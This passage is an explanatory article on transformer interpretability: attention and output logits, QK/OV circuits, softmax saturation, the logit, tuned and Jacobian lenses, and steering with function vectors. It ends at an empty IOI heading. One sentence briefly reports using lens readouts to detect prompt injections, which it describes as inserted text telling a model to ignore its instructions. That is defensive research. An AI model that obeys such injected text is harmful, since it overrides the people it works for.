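# Attention logits and output logits as measurements in transformer interpretability

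## Attention logits and output logits: what each one is

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, into a sequence of vectors. The vector at each position can depend on the tokens at other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models are based on it. Given some text, these language models assign every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next.

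A transformer computes two kinds of raw scores called logits. An attention logit is the score for a pair of positions in the text, and it helps determine how much one position draws on the other. Each token in the vocabulary has an output logit, which helps determine how probable that token is as the next one. The softmax function turns a list of either kind into positive shares that sum to 1. The word "logit" comes from statistics, where it means the logarithm of odds. That meaning still partly applies here, because the difference between two logits in the same list equals the logarithm of the ratio between their shares.

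Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. They use both kinds of logit as measurements to find out where in the network a prediction came from. Both are inputs to a softmax, but they measure different things, and algebraic steps that are valid for one are not always valid for the other.

### One token's path through the model

Take the text "The Colosseum is in", and follow its last token, " in". The model here is of the decoder-only kind. (The 2017 translation model also had an encoder, a separate stack of layers for the source sentence; GPT-style language models drop it.)

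The path begins with a table lookup. An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the vector for " in" becomes the starting state at the fourth position (if each word here is one token). Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers. Current models use longer vectors, some with tens of thousands of numbers.

From then on, every layer adds to that vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, and both terms mean multiplying by a matrix.

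Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and are the only components that move information from one position to another. The other part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). It multiplies the stream at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at that same position. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. After the last of them, the stream at the position of " in" is a sum:

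x_final = embedding + all head outputs at this position + all MLP outputs at this position

Whether the stream is a plain sum depends on where the model normalises its vectors, or rescales them to a standard size. The 2017 design normalised after every addition, so each layer rescaled everything that earlier layers had contributed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern models normalise the copy that each block takes as its input. The stream itself is therefore not rescaled, and much of what follows relies on this.

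The model normalises x_final one last time and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. This gives one output logit per token. The softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and ideally " Rome" has the largest.

### The attention logit

Inside a head, three matrices turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors. For position i, with stream x_i:

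q_i = W_Q x_i (the query)
k_i = W_K x_i (the key)
v_i = W_V x_i (the value)

The attention logit for a pair of positions, with the query at position i and the key at position j, is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by a constant:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax of s_ij over all permitted positions j gives the attention weights a_ij. The head averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, to bring it back to the full width of the stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory with addresses, in which the weights show which addresses match the request and the head returns the weighted average of their contents.

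A language model has to predict the next token without access to it, so each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a causal mask, which sets the logit of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero, and the weights on the allowed positions sum to 1.

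The division by √d_head sets the typical size of an attention logit. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so with 64 dimensions its standard deviation is 8. Two such dot products would typically differ by about 11, giving a ratio of attention weights of e^11, or roughly 60,000. One position would then take practically all of the attention before the head had learned anything. After division by 8, the typical difference is about 1.4 and the ratio of the weights is about 4. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled dot products had performed worse with long vectors because large values push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. A head that receives almost no gradient learns slowly.

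Papers use the term "attention score" inconsistently. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use it for the number before the softmax, and so does *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023), "attention scores or weights" are the numbers after the softmax. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, define attention logits as "attention scores prior to softmax", but they also measure how much attention score shifts from one position to another, which fits the weight better. This ambiguity can mislead readers, because a score of 0.9 is unremarkable for a logit but, as a weight, means that 90% of the attention goes to one position. Below, "attention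 logit" means s_ij and "attention weight" means a_ij.

### The output logit

Write u_t for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token t. The output logit of that token is

z_t = u_t · norm(x_final)

where some models add a constant for each token. The formula has no query and no second position. One vector from the text meets one fixed vector from the weights.

Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. This model can't use earlier text, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same term appears in every larger transformer, because the embedding stays in the residual stream to the end and makes its own contribution to the logits.

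That contribution is separable because the output logit is almost a linear function of the stream. The "almost" comes from the final normalisation. Layer normalisation, the common version, computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

in which σ(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is multiplying by γ. Adding β contributes a constant to each token's logit. Only the division by σ(x) breaks linearity, because σ depends on the whole vector. (Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square; the same argument applies.) So one takes the σ that the model actually computed on the prompt and treats it as a fixed number. With the linear steps folded into the unembedding row, which turns u_t into a slightly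 different vector ũ_t, the logit becomes

z_t = (1/σ) ũ_t · x_final + constant_t

Since x_final is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. If three components contribute 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to a logit of 4, doubling the first one's output would leave the other two terms unchanged and raise the logit to 6.5. *DePass* (2025) uses the same identity to split a target token's logit over any set of additive parts of the final state, with contributions that sum exactly to the logit. Direct logit attribution, the most widely used method of this kind, scores each head and MLP by its term.

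Treating σ as fixed is a convenience, though, and its value applies to only one prompt. Removing a component also changes σ, which rescales every other term. Because all tokens share the same σ, this scales the gaps between their logits by the same factor (apart from the constants), so it can change the model's confidence more easily than its top-ranked token.

### Linear in one stream, bilinear in two

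The attention logit does not split up so simply. Substituting the definitions of query and key gives

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_head

and the residual stream now appears twice, once at the position that attends and once at the position it attends to. Mathematicians call such a function bilinear: it is linear in x_i so long as x_j stays fixed, and linear in x_j so long as x_i stays fixed, but not linear in both together. Leaving normalisation aside, doubling one stream doubles the logit, while doubling both multiplies it by four. When a position attends to itself the two streams are the same vector and the function is quadratic.

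For attribution, this means that each term of an attention logit belongs to a pair of parts, one from the query side and one from the key side. If x_i is a sum of 3 parts and x_j a sum of 4, the logit is a sum of 12 products. Suppose one part of the query-side stream directs attention to names. However large that part is, it adds nothing to the logit at a position where the key-side stream contains no information about a name. Its contribution to attention can therefore be measured only for a particular key, whereas a part's contribution to an output logit can be measured on its own. For a given key, the attention logit is still linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues divide the query into components and read off each one's share of the logit. Kamath and colleagues divide both sides and list the products by size, which they call QK attribution.

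Normalisation complicates this case too, because a head normally takes its input from a normalised copy of the stream. The calculation therefore has to hold two scales fixed, one at the query position and one at the key position. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the matrix between the two streams varies with the distance between the two positions.

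### The QK and OV matrices

In that formula W_Q and W_K never act separately. Only their product matters, and Elhage and colleagues gave it a name, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The matrices for values and outputs likewise occur only as a product, W_OV = W_O W_V. With these two, everything a head adds at position i fits on one line:

head output at i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, where a_ij comes from the softmax of x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

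The QK circuit (W_QK) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_OV) separately determines what the head writes from a position if it attends there. This separation is hard to see in the original description of the transformer, which joins the outputs of all heads into one long vector before multiplying by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the residual stream. Researchers studying attention heads still start from this decomposition, as in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026).

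In a very small model one can go further and read both circuits straight from the weights, without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs. There the stream that enters a head is just the token embedding, so placing the embedding matrix on both sides of W_QK gives a table with tokens along both edges:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

Each entry shows how strongly one token, as the current one, attends to another token earlier in the text (up to the factor √d_head, and leaving position aside). The second table is

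W_U W_OV W_E

and its entries show by how much an earlier token, once the head attends to it fully, raises or lowers the output logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a table like this has around 2.5 billion entries. The first holds attention logits and the second holds output logits, so the two measurements meet here within a single head.

Large entries in the two tables combine to form what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a next token that the head makes more likely. For "keep … in mind", the first table has a high entry for "in" attending to "keep", and the second has a high entry for "keep" raising "mind". The same head also supports "keep … at bay". But the second table doesn't include the current token, so when "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", the head raises "mind" and "bay" in the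 same way after either one. It therefore also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, which follow directly from the separation between the circuits.

The tables mostly showed copying. In the most common pattern, an attended token raises its own output logit, and the current token attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" counts copying heads using the eigenvalues of the second table. A positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises the logits of that same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. The paper treats this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

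A table entry near zero may only mean that another head already does the same job, and the tables are far too large for anyone to read in full. They also describe a complete model only when it has one layer and no MLPs. From the second layer on, a head's input contains the outputs of earlier heads, so its attention logits depend on text that a table of token pairs leaves out. Any MLPs in between also put a non-linear function between the tokens and the head's input. For a large model, the two circuits still correctly describe what each head does to its input, but finding out what that input is requires running the model.

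### The same three scores, read twice

The softmax of a list of scores gives each entry k the share

share_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Suppose the scores are 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99.

| Score | Exponential | Share | Share if the top score is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

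If a head at the third position of a text has attention logits of 4, 2 and 0 for the first, second and third positions, softmax converts them to weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The head multiplies the OV circuit's output for each position by that position's weight and adds the sum of all three to the residual stream.

The same numbers could instead be output logits in a model whose whole vocabulary is " Rome", " Paris" and " Milan". The next token is then " Rome" with probability 0.867, " Paris" with probability 0.117 and " Milan" with probability 0.016. The arithmetic is identical, but if the model samples, it produces exactly one of the three tokens rather than a blend.

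Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax shares unchanged. The exponentials of 14, 12 and 10 are each about 22,000 times larger than before, but so is their sum, so the factor cancels. The shares depend only on the gaps between scores, because the ratio of any two shares is the exponential of the difference between their scores. A gap of 2 gives a ratio of e², or about 7.4, which matches the shares of 0.867 and 0.117. Multiplying the scores changes the gaps and therefore the shares. Doubling all three to 8, 4 and 0, for example, raises the top share from 0.867 to 0.982.

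A single logit therefore has no meaning by itself. Next to scores of 2 and 0, an attention logit of 4 gets 87% of the attention. Next to fifty other positions that each score 2, it gets 13%, though its odds against any one of them are still 7.4 to 1. Logits of 4 in two different softmaxes can't be compared either, whether the softmaxes differ in head, query position or prompt. Elhage and colleagues found that entries for different current tokens in their QK table are not on a common scale, and they saw no clearly right way to put them on one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that output logits also have an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the output.

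The shared constant also causes trouble when researchers split a logit into parts, because some parts can be large and have no effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* expands the attention logit over features, which are directions in the stream that each stand for some property, plus a constant bias vector on both the query and key sides. Some of the resulting terms combine a query-side feature with the key-side bias. If normalisation and positional encoding leave that bias the same at every position, such a term adds an equal amount to all of the query's logits and cancels in the softmax. It may make up much of the attention logit without explaining why the head attended to one position over another. The equivalent for output logits is a component that raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary equally, or of every name when the question is which name the model will choose.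 Taking the difference between two output logits removes whatever they have in common, which is the main reason so many experiments in this field report a logit difference.

### Saturation

The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the top score from 4 to 8. Its probability rises from 0.867 to 0.997. Its lead over the runner-up triples from 2 to 6, and the odds between them increase from 7.4:1 to about 400:1. Someone looking only at the probability would see a modest improvement. The log probability also changes little when the probability is near 1, rising from −0.143 to −0.003 while the logit rises by 4.

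Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning from their experiments. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In one example, they transplanted internal values layer by layer in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several measures of success. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference coincided with a jump in the probability, after which the probability and its logarithm flattened out. The rank of the right answer changed only near layer 15, where its logit overtook those of the last competing answers. Someone looking only at rank or probability would conclude that one or two layers produced the whole effect.

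They also prefer the logit difference because the residual stream is a sum, so a component can add a fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do, which it cannot easily do with probability. But the logit difference also goes up when the wrong answer's logit falls and the right answer's doesn't rise, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

However, logit changes are easy to overinterpret where the softmax is saturated. A component that raises the top logit from 4 to 8 in this region makes a large contribution in logits but barely changes what the model will write on that prompt. Which of these effects matters depends on whether the question is about mechanism or behaviour.

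Saturation affects how an attention head trains and how it can be analyzed, as well as how its scores are read. The slope of a share with respect to its own score is share × (1 − share), which falls by a factor of about forty between the two columns, from 0.115 to 0.003. Vaswani and colleagues worried about this vanishing gradient. It also makes gradient-based attribution misleading. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head (a head that continues a repeated sequence) puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient on that token's key is close to zero, so a gradient-based method will attribute little to that token.

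### Where the numbers go afterwards

The main difference between the two logits is how the model uses them. Attention weights multiply vectors, and the products are added to the residual stream, from which every later layer takes its input. A change to one attention logit in layer 3 can therefore alter the queries and keys of layer 4, where the heads of layer 4 attend, and eventually any output logit. No component of the same forward pass takes the output probabilities as input, and only the sampled token is fed into the next step.

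An output logit scores a candidate for the next token, which is what we want to explain. An attention logit affects that prediction only indirectly, depending on what the OV circuit writes from the attended position and how later layers use it. An attention weight of 0.9 on a position with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues found heads that use certain tokens as a resting place in this way, so they plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses a stricter measure, multiplying the weight by how far the head's output from that position points towards the answer.

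Elhage and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that shows where the non-linearity is. One runs an attention-only model, records every attention weight, then runs the model again with those weights frozen at their recorded values. In the second run, ignoring normalisation, the output logits are a linear function of the input tokens and can be traced back to them by multiplication alone. Freezing the weights shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did.

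Neither way of reading logits shows what would have happened if a component had behaved differently, so researchers test this by intervening in the network. In ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on an unrelated prompt, and then run the rest of the model. If the logit difference falls, the prediction depended on that component, at least for the prompts tested.

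Activation patching saves an internal value from a run on one prompt and inserts it at the same place in a run on another. For example, suppose we save a value from a run on "The Louvre is in" and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If this shifts the output logits from " Rome" towards " Paris", the value carries information about the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark.

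## Reading a prediction before it is finished: from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The output logits come from the residual stream after the last layer. The stream is just as wide after every earlier layer, though, so a researcher can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding partway through the model and see which tokens come out on top. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. With h_ℓ for the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, it computes

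logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The final residual stream is h_ℓ plus everything that later layers add, so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing. It projects the running total h_ℓ onto the vocabulary, whereas direct logit attribution projects each addition separately.

### GPT-2, layer by layer

nostalgebraist worked mainly with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the resulting grid, each column was a position in the text, each row was a layer, and each cell held the lens's top token.

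At the earliest layers, the lens often produced nonsense, such as "Garland". At later layers it produced words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses that were often close to the final distribution long before the last layer. After "an aut", it produced "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer and the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175", it produced "million" for some layers and then a comma, which was the model's actual prediction, though the text continued with "billion". A second grid showed the rank of the model's final top choice at each layer. By the middle layers, that token had usually moved most of the way up the ranking, even where the order of the leading candidates was still wrong.

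GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the lens more or less returns the input token. That token stopped being the top prediction almost immediately, although nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from layers that resemble the input to layers that resemble the output. The first version of the post described this as a jump straight into "output space", measured by KL divergence, which scores how badly one probability distribution fits another. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first. Measured from the input's side, the jump was much smaller, and input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

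In one logit lens example, a text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" next, but at the second "say" the lens shows the word only in the final few layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, the token ranks very high through the layers. Perhaps the word stayed available there and attention heads copied it to the second "say" only in late layers. It may also have reached the second "say" early, in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick out. The lens can't distinguish these two cases.

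### Why one unembedding can serve many layers, and when it can't

The logit lens assumes that a direction which raises the logit for " Rome" at the final layer already represents " Rome" many layers earlier. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. nostalgebraist imagines a model that rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and corrects for the rotation in all later computation. It would produce the same outputs as GPT-2, but the lens would return gibberish. The assumption is plausible for GPT-2 because each layer adds to the residual stream, which tends to preserve the coordinates, and because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones.

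The assumption becomes less reliable further from the output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, attribute this to two causes. One is that the logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero, although those additions need not average zero. If they have a large constant part, the unembedding has only received vectors that include it and can't handle an early state without it.

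The coordinates of the residual stream also change between layers. A few dimensions can have enormous variance at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, two of them first appear at layer 4. Such a dimension also dominates the σ in the final normalisation, which shrinks all the other dimensions. Even without these outliers, the correlations between dimensions change steadily with depth, and often sharply at the last layer.

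The logit lens barely works on some models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even when modified to keep the model's last layer in place. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, and compared this with the average under the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. Bias this large affects how to read a column of the grid. If the lens underrates a common word at layer 10 on every text, the word's later rise is predictable and needn't reflect anything the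 model computed from the prompt.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing additions, and the matrix A_ℓ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The model itself stays frozen. Training starts from the identity matrix, which is the plain logit lens, and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

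average over text of KL(final output distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so learning facts about language that the model lacks does not improve the match. A full set of lenses took under an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and with far less bias, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. To test whether the lens relied on anything the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

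The layer-by-layer readouts were less convincing as a security tool. They detected prompt injections (inserted text that tells a model to ignore its instructions) almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a detector that used only the middle layer's raw state did at least as well on eight of the nine.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), replacing the raw lens with a learned one raised mid-layer decoding accuracy from about 0.05 to 0.08 to about 0.30 to 0.36. The model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters and is built from bounded units meant to be easy to interpret. Oskin trained each design once. The figures may not carry over to ordinary large models, though Oskin describes the pattern as the standard one.

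In Oskin's worked example, the prompt is "It was the best of times, it was the" and the model answers "worst". The lenses decode what each layer's attention and MLP write, not the running total. With the raw lens, words such as "best" and "worst" appear only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" ranks fifth among the tokens that layer 3's MLP promotes, and the top token for layer 5's MLP is "opposite". Oskin puts the gain at six layers. The comparison somewhat favors the tuned lens, because Oskin read the raw lens only at the final position but read the tuned lens at whichever earlier position was most relevant to the task.

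### The Jacobian lens, step by step

A lens trained to reproduce a model's final output can hide the steps that lead to it. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might represent a spider on the way to "8", but the training objective rewards the lens for showing "8" as early as it can and penalises it for showing "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that a tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. The paper proposes a matrix computed from the model's own derivatives instead of learned through training.

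A very slight change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at position t and, through attention, at later positions. For a small enough change, the shift at position t′ is the Jacobian matrix, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, times the change. This matrix has one row and one column for each dimension of the stream, and each entry measures how strongly one number at layer ℓ influences one number in the final stream.

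Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices on 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text and average them over the prompts, over source positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read a state from a new prompt, they multiply it by J_ℓ and continue as in the logit lens:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

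Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, and in the last several layers the two lenses give nearly the same readouts. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means that states like this one tend to make the token more likely at some point from here on, not that it is likely to come next. The calculation takes a rule that holds for tiny changes and applies it to the whole state, so it is an approximation even before the averaging.

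The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes effects specific to that prompt with effects that hold across contexts. On the spider prompt, a push along the "spider" direction would raise " 8", since the prompt asks for a number of legs. In a text about insects in the garden, the same push might raise " web", and in one about phobias, " fear". In all these contexts, the push makes " spider" more likely whenever there is an occasion to name the animal.

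As an invented example, suppose that in each of ten prompts the push raises " spider" by 1 and one other token by 3, with that other token different in each prompt. The other token dominates in any single prompt. In the average, " spider" still rises by 1, but each of the others rises by only 0.3. Averaging therefore keeps the general disposition to say the word and mostly removes the effects of how particular prompts use it.

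### A spider in Claude Sonnet 4.5

On the legs prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model's answer depended on this representation. At each layer ℓ, each token has its own direction, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. They measured how much of the state lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts at every position, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

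Across 50 prompts of this kind, with randomly chosen replacements, such a swap made the matching new answer the top output in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is hard to explain if the swap works only because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

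The lens works only in part of the model, which in these experiments ran from about layer 38 to layer 92 on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Before this range the readouts are mostly noise, and after it they turn into the token the model is about to produce. Within the range, readouts can appear in the same order as the steps of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 became the top readout at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end.

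The early noise could come from the lens rather than the model. However, an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that something changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it was close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This makes the boundary more credible, though it doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

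The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, because it has one direction per token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate, and some readouts make no sense to anyone. Other methods use a language model to describe an activation in free text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys two of them, Patchscopes and LatentQA, alongside the lenses. According to Gurnee and colleagues, free-text methods can express longer concepts but take more compute and are more likely to produce made-up descriptions.

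### What does a lens measure?

nostalgebraist described the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, and Belrose and colleagues call the series of readouts a prediction trajectory. On this view each layer revises a guess about the next token. The converging guesses in GPT-2 fit that description well. The spider and the arithmetic fit it badly, because "spider" is a poor guess at what follows "is", and 21 is not a rough draft of 49.

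A more sceptical view is that a lens picks up whatever correlates with the final answer. This worry applies mainly to the tuned lens, which is trained only to predict that answer. Belrose and colleagues' correlation of 0.89 partly addresses it by showing that the lens uses directions that affect the model's output, but it does not show that the tokens the lens prints name what those directions represent. In Oskin's example, a tuned lens showed the intermediate step "opposite" and not just the answer, which is evidence against the strongest version of the worry.

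Gurnee and colleagues hold that their lens measures a causal disposition: what the state would make the model say, given the occasion. Their best evidence comes from splitting a concept in two. They took the average state just before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and separated the result into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it changed what the model reported having in mind far more often, bringing the new concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder at the same strength. (The paper goes further and likens these representations to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness, which the readouts do not require.)

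But the lens can correctly read out a disposition that plays no part in the model's output on that prompt. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. An intervention on the same prompt is needed to show whether a readout affects the output. These tests covered only eight passages and come from the paper that introduced the method.

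The choice of lens depends on the purpose. The tuned lens suits forecasting the output from a middle layer, because it is trained to do that. For finding intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues rank it below both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. They still find the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable in earlier layers.

### Steering a model along directions the lenses don't decode

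All three lenses translate a state into tokens, so they may miss a state that determines which task the model does without corresponding to any word. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used function vectors to look for such states. To make one, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding this difference to the residual stream on a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples.

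The study covered 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf compared steering accuracy with the logit lens's accuracy at its best layer, counting the lens as correct if the right token was among its top ten. The threshold for success was 10% accuracy for both. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the lens could decode the task but the vector couldn't steer it. There were three of these, and ten where the vector could steer but the lens couldn't decode.

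| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens decodes the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't decode it | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was capitals on the Llama base model, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.88, while the lens never got above 0.056. (The paper also reports 0.665 for steering on this task, averaged over phrasings, which is still far higher.) The vectors also looked meaningless through the unembedding. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave top tokens such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf concludes that a function vector encodes an instruction to compute something rather than the answer.

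A tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 such gaps, but it was much weaker than Belrose and colleagues' version. It could rescale and shift each dimension separately but couldn't mix dimensions, so it couldn't undo a rotation. Nadaf also trained it to match the final stream rather than the final output distribution. A small neural network trained to read out the answers recovered 5 of the 10 cases in the table (the number of gaps differs between parts of the paper), so in those five the state did contain information about the answer.

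The comparison is also between two different runs, because Nadaf took these lens readings from prompts without the vector. With the vector added, the results differed by model family. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens's accuracy at naming an object's colour rose from 0.012 to 0.918, so the lens could decode the steered state there. On Llama and Gemma, the readings for the undecodable tasks hardly changed.

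Those last readings are odd because, after the final layer, the logit lens is the model's own output. If steering had made the expected token the likely next one, the lens would have shown it there. Yet its best score at any layer for capitals on the Llama base model was 0.078. The scoring may explain this. Nadaf counted steering as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored on one particular token coming next. Unless the two runs used different settings, many of the steered answers must have begun with some other token, perhaps an article or a variant of the name without its leading space. At least part of the gap on Llama would then come from the scoring and not from anything hidden in the model.

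The incoherent tokens from the vectors themselves don't depend on that scoring, so they are the stronger evidence that a direction can steer a model without resembling its answer. It is not known whether the Jacobian lens would do better. Nadaf's study came out before the lens did, and layer 4 of 32 is well within the first third of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in the Claude models.

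## Which heads name the right person: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

A lens decodes the residual stream as a whole, so it can show at which layer an answer appears but not which component wrote it. To find the component, researchers split the final output logits into the amounts that each head and MLP adds. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this kind of analysis on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to know how it completes the prompt

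"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

with " Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: of the two people, name the one who appears only once.

### Why Mary minus John

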